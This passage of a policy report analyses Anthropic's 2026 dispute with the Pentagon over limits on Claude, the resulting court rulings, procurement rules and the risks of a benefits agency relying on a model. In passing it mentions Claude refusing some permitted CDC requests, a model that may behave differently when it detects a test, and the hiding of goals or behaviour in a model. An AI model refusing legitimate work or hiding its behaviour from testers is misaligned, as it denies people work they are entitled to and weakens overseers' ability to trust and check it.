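The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, complained that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports linked the operation to the capture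 of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February, having repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

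Version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped the commitment to pause over catastrophic risk, took effect on the day of that meeting. Yet Anthropic was risking all its federal business to keep two contract terms. The RSP has no threshold for surveillance or autonomous weapons, so Anthropic could have accepted the Pentagon's wording without breaking the policy.

### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

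On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He then made formal determinations under two laws, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The department's staff had 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

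Other agencies acted within days. The Treasury ended its use of Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater".

The government's justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government did not rebut this. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the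 latest contract wording and said he thought they were "very close".

### Why two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority over cases under one of the two laws. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court thought that avoiding judicial interference with military technology during a conflict mattered more than the financial risk to one company.

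| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2011 procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by anyone, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
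| Advance notice | The government had to give it | Any failure to give it did no harm |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The courts could reach different results on the designations partly because the 2018 law is broader. Writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. Anthropic's intentions didn't matter, even if they were noble, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why".

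Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered only deceptive and subversive acts, because it lists manipulation beside sabotage and malicious tampering. She did not think Congress had meant it for a contractor that openly enforces limits on the use of its product. Frazier similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary when the wording of the law indicated a different kind of threat.

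The courts disagree more directly about the government's motive. Lin thought officials wanted to make an example of a critic. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found it had not caused the exclusion. Michael's email of 4 March supports Katsas on this point, since the department was apparently willing to sign a contract with its critic if they could agree on the wording. But the email also makes it hard to believe the department feared sabotage.

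The majority's reading could affect scaling policies too. A developer that trains a model to refuse questions about nerve agents is also preventing the model from doing something, and under this reading the developer's good intentions don't matter. A future defence secretary might therefore call a safeguard against catastrophe a supply chain risk. The court did not consider such a case, and the secretary would still have to justify the decision. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, warns that the ruling has increased uncertainty for contractors.

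On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the designation under the 2018 law stands, so Claude remains excluded from the department's systems and from contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling removed the wider bans, although Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

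### Should a company be able to limit an elected government?

The Pentagon's best argument is that an unelected executive overrules elected officials when his company forbids something the law allows and the government depends on its product. Voters can replace a president and Congress can stop funding a programme, but neither can replace Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Military planners also need to know what their tools will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. For example, the company might interpret "mass surveillance" more broadly than the department does.

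Refusing to supply a model is a much weaker power than a veto, because the Pentagon could use another company's model. Hegseth said he had many to choose from. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* notes that usage policies are common among AI vendors. The department had worked under these two limits for months without calling them a security risk. If it no longer wanted to, ordinary procurement law allowed it to choose another supplier, as an analysis in Lawfare points out. Lin also recognised that the department was free to choose.

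"All lawful uses" also protects the public less than it seems to. US agencies can buy Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine such data into profiles of millions of people. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can change its own directive. Without a statute, the public has to rely on limits that the company or the department sets for itself. Congress could replace these limits with a law that applies to every supplier.

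Until it does, Anthropic's two limits seem defensible because it stated them openly and the government could buy elsewhere. A limit hidden in a model's training would be much worse, since officials might discover it only when they needed the model. Even well-meant safeguards can cause trouble for an agency. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem.

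The case for limits also weakens if only one company can supply an important ability. This came close to happening in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Mythos, a model capable of hacking, to selected organisations. The company briefed senior officials before the release and later gave government partners access, in some cases for free. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk weeks earlier.

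Somebody had to choose the first users, because giving everyone access at once would also have helped attackers. Briefing the government first was sensible, but the RSP contains no criteria for which public bodies should get a restricted model. A city government or a foreign health service had no right to be considered and nowhere to appeal if Anthropic left it out, even though it might be running the same vulnerable software as the agencies that got access.

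### What do procurement rules require?

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Defense Department contract for AI services. The order changed the department's approach as well as its wording. Only five months earlier, the department had published guidance on acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the dispute with Anthropic revealed a conflicted strategy.

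The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets more detailed rules for civilian agencies. Its April 2025 memo, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, keep a human in charge and offer the people affected a way to appeal. An agency that can't inspect the model must test it in other ways, for instance by sending it questions and checking the answers. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases.

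A companion memo, M-25-22, covers contracts. Agencies should secure the right to keep testing a system and should ask vendors to notify them before adding new AI features. Vendors may not train their models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. Neither memo applies to national security systems. A third memo, from December 2025, tells agencies to obtain a language model's acceptable-use policy and a document such as a system card. An agency can therefore learn what the developer publishes about a model, but the memos don't require the developer to share an unredacted risk assessment.

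In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a standard clause that would give civilian agencies the right to use AI for any lawful government purpose. It would also bar vendors from making a model refuse requests because of the vendors' own discretionary policies. Read broadly, the clause could prohibit a classifier that a developer's scaling policy calls for but no law requires. Such a clause needs an exception for safeguards against catastrophic misuse, because an agency's account can be stolen and its employees can misuse a model.

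Canada's rules for government software depend on the decision that the software will affect. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, federal departments must rate each system from level I to level IV by its likely impact and publish the assessment. They must also test for bias before launch, tell people that software is involved, explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. If a department uses proprietary software, it must keep the right to access and test it when an audit, investigation or court case requires it. Otherwise, a vendor's trade secrets could prevent a court from finding out why somebody lost a benefit.

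### Does SB 53 yield to a federal contract?

By its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. The rest of the Act still applies, and the exception does not cover contracts with states or cities.

Suppose a developer trains a very large model only for an intelligence agency, under a contract that forbids the developer to reveal that the model exists. SB 53 would normally require the developer to publish a report when it makes the model available to the agency. The developer can't comply with both the contract and SB 53, so the contract prevails. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't create such a conflict by itself, because SB 53 doesn't restrict what customers do.

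Safeguards are a harder case. If a developer's legal framework promises classifiers on every model and a federal contract requires a version without them, the contract again prevails. If the contract only allows the developer to remove the classifiers, the developer can keep them and obey both, so California could still enforce the promise. But a developer helps write its own contracts, so it could agree to a term that frees it from an inconvenient promise. Unlike a federal law preempting SB 53, the contract doesn't need a vote in Congress, and if it is secret, the attorney general may never learn of it.

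### A benefits agency buys a cleared model

Suppose a federal agency that pays disability benefits wants to use a model to check whether people still qualify. The model reads each recipient's file, summarises the medical evidence and recommends whether to continue the payments, and a caseworker decides. The developer has released the model under its scaling policy, and its chief executive has approved a report that found a low risk of catastrophe.

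Some of the evidence behind that finding is relevant to the agency, since a model that deceives its users would be dangerous in any office. Anthropic expects that its threshold for misaligned models may eventually apply to systems used within government. But nobody was required to check whether the model can read a disability file correctly.

If 60,000 of the people the agency reviews in a year still qualify, and the model wrongly recommends stopping payments to 3 percent of them, it makes 1,800 mistakes. If caseworkers catch a third of these, 1,200 people lose their benefits. If a quarter of those people appeal and win, 900 still go without money they are entitled to. A scaling policy does not count this harm as a risk, because it is neither sudden nor catastrophic.

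The average can also hide bias. Suppose 12,000 of the 60,000 people have medical records translated from another language. The model makes mistakes in 7 percent of their cases, or 840, and in 2 percent of the other 48,000, or 960, which gives the same total of 1,800. People with translated records are a fifth of the group but suffer nearly half of the mistakes. A developer may publish general tests of bias in its system card, but those tests are unlikely to include translated medical records.

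Appeal rights depend on the agency and the law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing, partly because recipients could see the reasons and respond first. If the agency's only explanation is the model's summary, a recipient may not be able to tell which evidence counted against them. The summary may also be convincing without giving the real basis for the model's recommendation.

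Much simpler software has caused this kind of harm. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system that accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. When the state reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings, it concluded that 93 percent were wrong. A model can be harmless by every standard in a scaling policy and still be unfit for a benefits office, so an agency that cites the developer's clearance as evidence of fitness has misunderstood what that clearance covers.

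### Can an agency rely on a decision it cannot inspect?

For catastrophic risks, the agency does depend on the developer's judgement. If a public body decided whether a dangerous model was safe to release, it would usually have to publish its reasons, and people harmed by the decision might be able to challenge it in court. Anthropic's executives can make that decision in private. The public had no part in writing the standard they apply and has no right to advance notice of changes.

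Government business can make the decision even harder to inspect. The RSP lets Anthropic redact a Risk Report to comply with national security restrictions or contracts with third parties, so an agency's contract could keep the public from reading part of the assessment. A version sold only to governments may not have to appear in a Risk Report, because it is not clearly either "publicly deployed" or internal. Anthropic could include it voluntarily, and should say whether it does.

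Defenders of private release decisions can reply that no agency has to buy the model. Governments rely on private standards for many products, and the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance and tests each new Claude model before using it. A change to the RSP also can't alter a model that an agency already has on its own systems. An agency that connects to a developer's commercial service has less protection, because the developer can replace the model or change the filters around it.

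These replies are convincing for ordinary performance, which an agency can check for itself, but weaker for catastrophic risk. A benefits agency can't run biological weapons trials or search for hidden goals, and refusing to buy a dangerous model doesn't protect citizens if the developer sells it to everyone else. A central regulator with access to the confidential evidence is better placed to judge that risk. The European Union's AI Office has the power to demand such evidence, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

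### Which remedies would work?

An agency could write the developer's promises into its contract. If it attached a dated copy of the scaling policy, later amendments would not change the developer's obligations under the contract. The agency could also require the developer to disclose any safeguard that stopped working. The contract would make some voluntary promises enforceable, but only by the agency. For the benefits office, contract terms setting a maximum error rate and a duty to keep records for appeals would be more useful than anything in the scaling policy.

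The dispute with the Pentagon shows why contracts alone may not restrain a government's use of a model. Anthropic's limits would have protected Americans from surveillance, but they were not parties to the contract and probably couldn't have enforced it. Anthropic could not see whether the department kept to the limits, and the department used its power as a customer to demand that Anthropic remove them. Many agencies also get their models through a cloud provider or a contractor and have no direct agreement with the developer. Publishing the usage terms of government contracts, with exceptions for genuine secrets, would at least let legislators and journalists object when the two sides weaken those terms.

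Notice of changes is easy to give and would help more agencies. If a developer replaces the benefits agency's model, the old test results no longer apply, even if the new model is better on average. Ninety days' notice, with the old model still available, would give the agency time to repeat its tests. Notice of a change to the scaling policy is less urgent for such an agency.

Testing works best when an agency knows the right answer. The benefits agency could give the model old files on which experienced staff agree. With 100 files from each language group, it would expect about 2 mistakes in one group and 7 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. With 1,000 from each, it would expect about 20 and 70, a difference that would be very hard to dismiss as chance. It would then have to test the caseworkers and the model together, because tired staff may approve whatever the model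 recommends.

The Pentagon feared that a developer had hidden something in a model, which is much harder to test for. Lin criticised the government for not explaining why its own tests would miss hidden biases. The government could reasonably have answered that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. But as the government conceded, that problem affects every developer's models, so it was a poor reason to exclude only Anthropic's.

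*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) proposes dividing authority between the developer and the organisation that uses the model. The developer would decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because it knows the model best. The organisation would have the final say over each important action, because it knows the circumstances and has to answer for the result. Wang works for a company and promotes his own system for recording such decisions, but his comparison of public frameworks supports the general idea. Even the EU's AI Act, which puts heavy duties on developers, gives separate responsibilities to organisations that use high-risk systems.

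This division suits the case of the benefits agency, which should never be able to blame the developer for stopping somebody's payments. It doesn't settle the Pentagon dispute, in which the developer wanted to rule out categories of use for reasons largely unrelated to whether the model was safe to release. Wang also assumes that the organisation using the model bears the consequences of its actions. A company that makes a bad purchase loses its own money, but when a benefits agency makes a mistake, most of the cost falls on the person whose payments stop. That person needs to be able to appeal to somebody outside the agency who can see the evidence and order the agency to pay.
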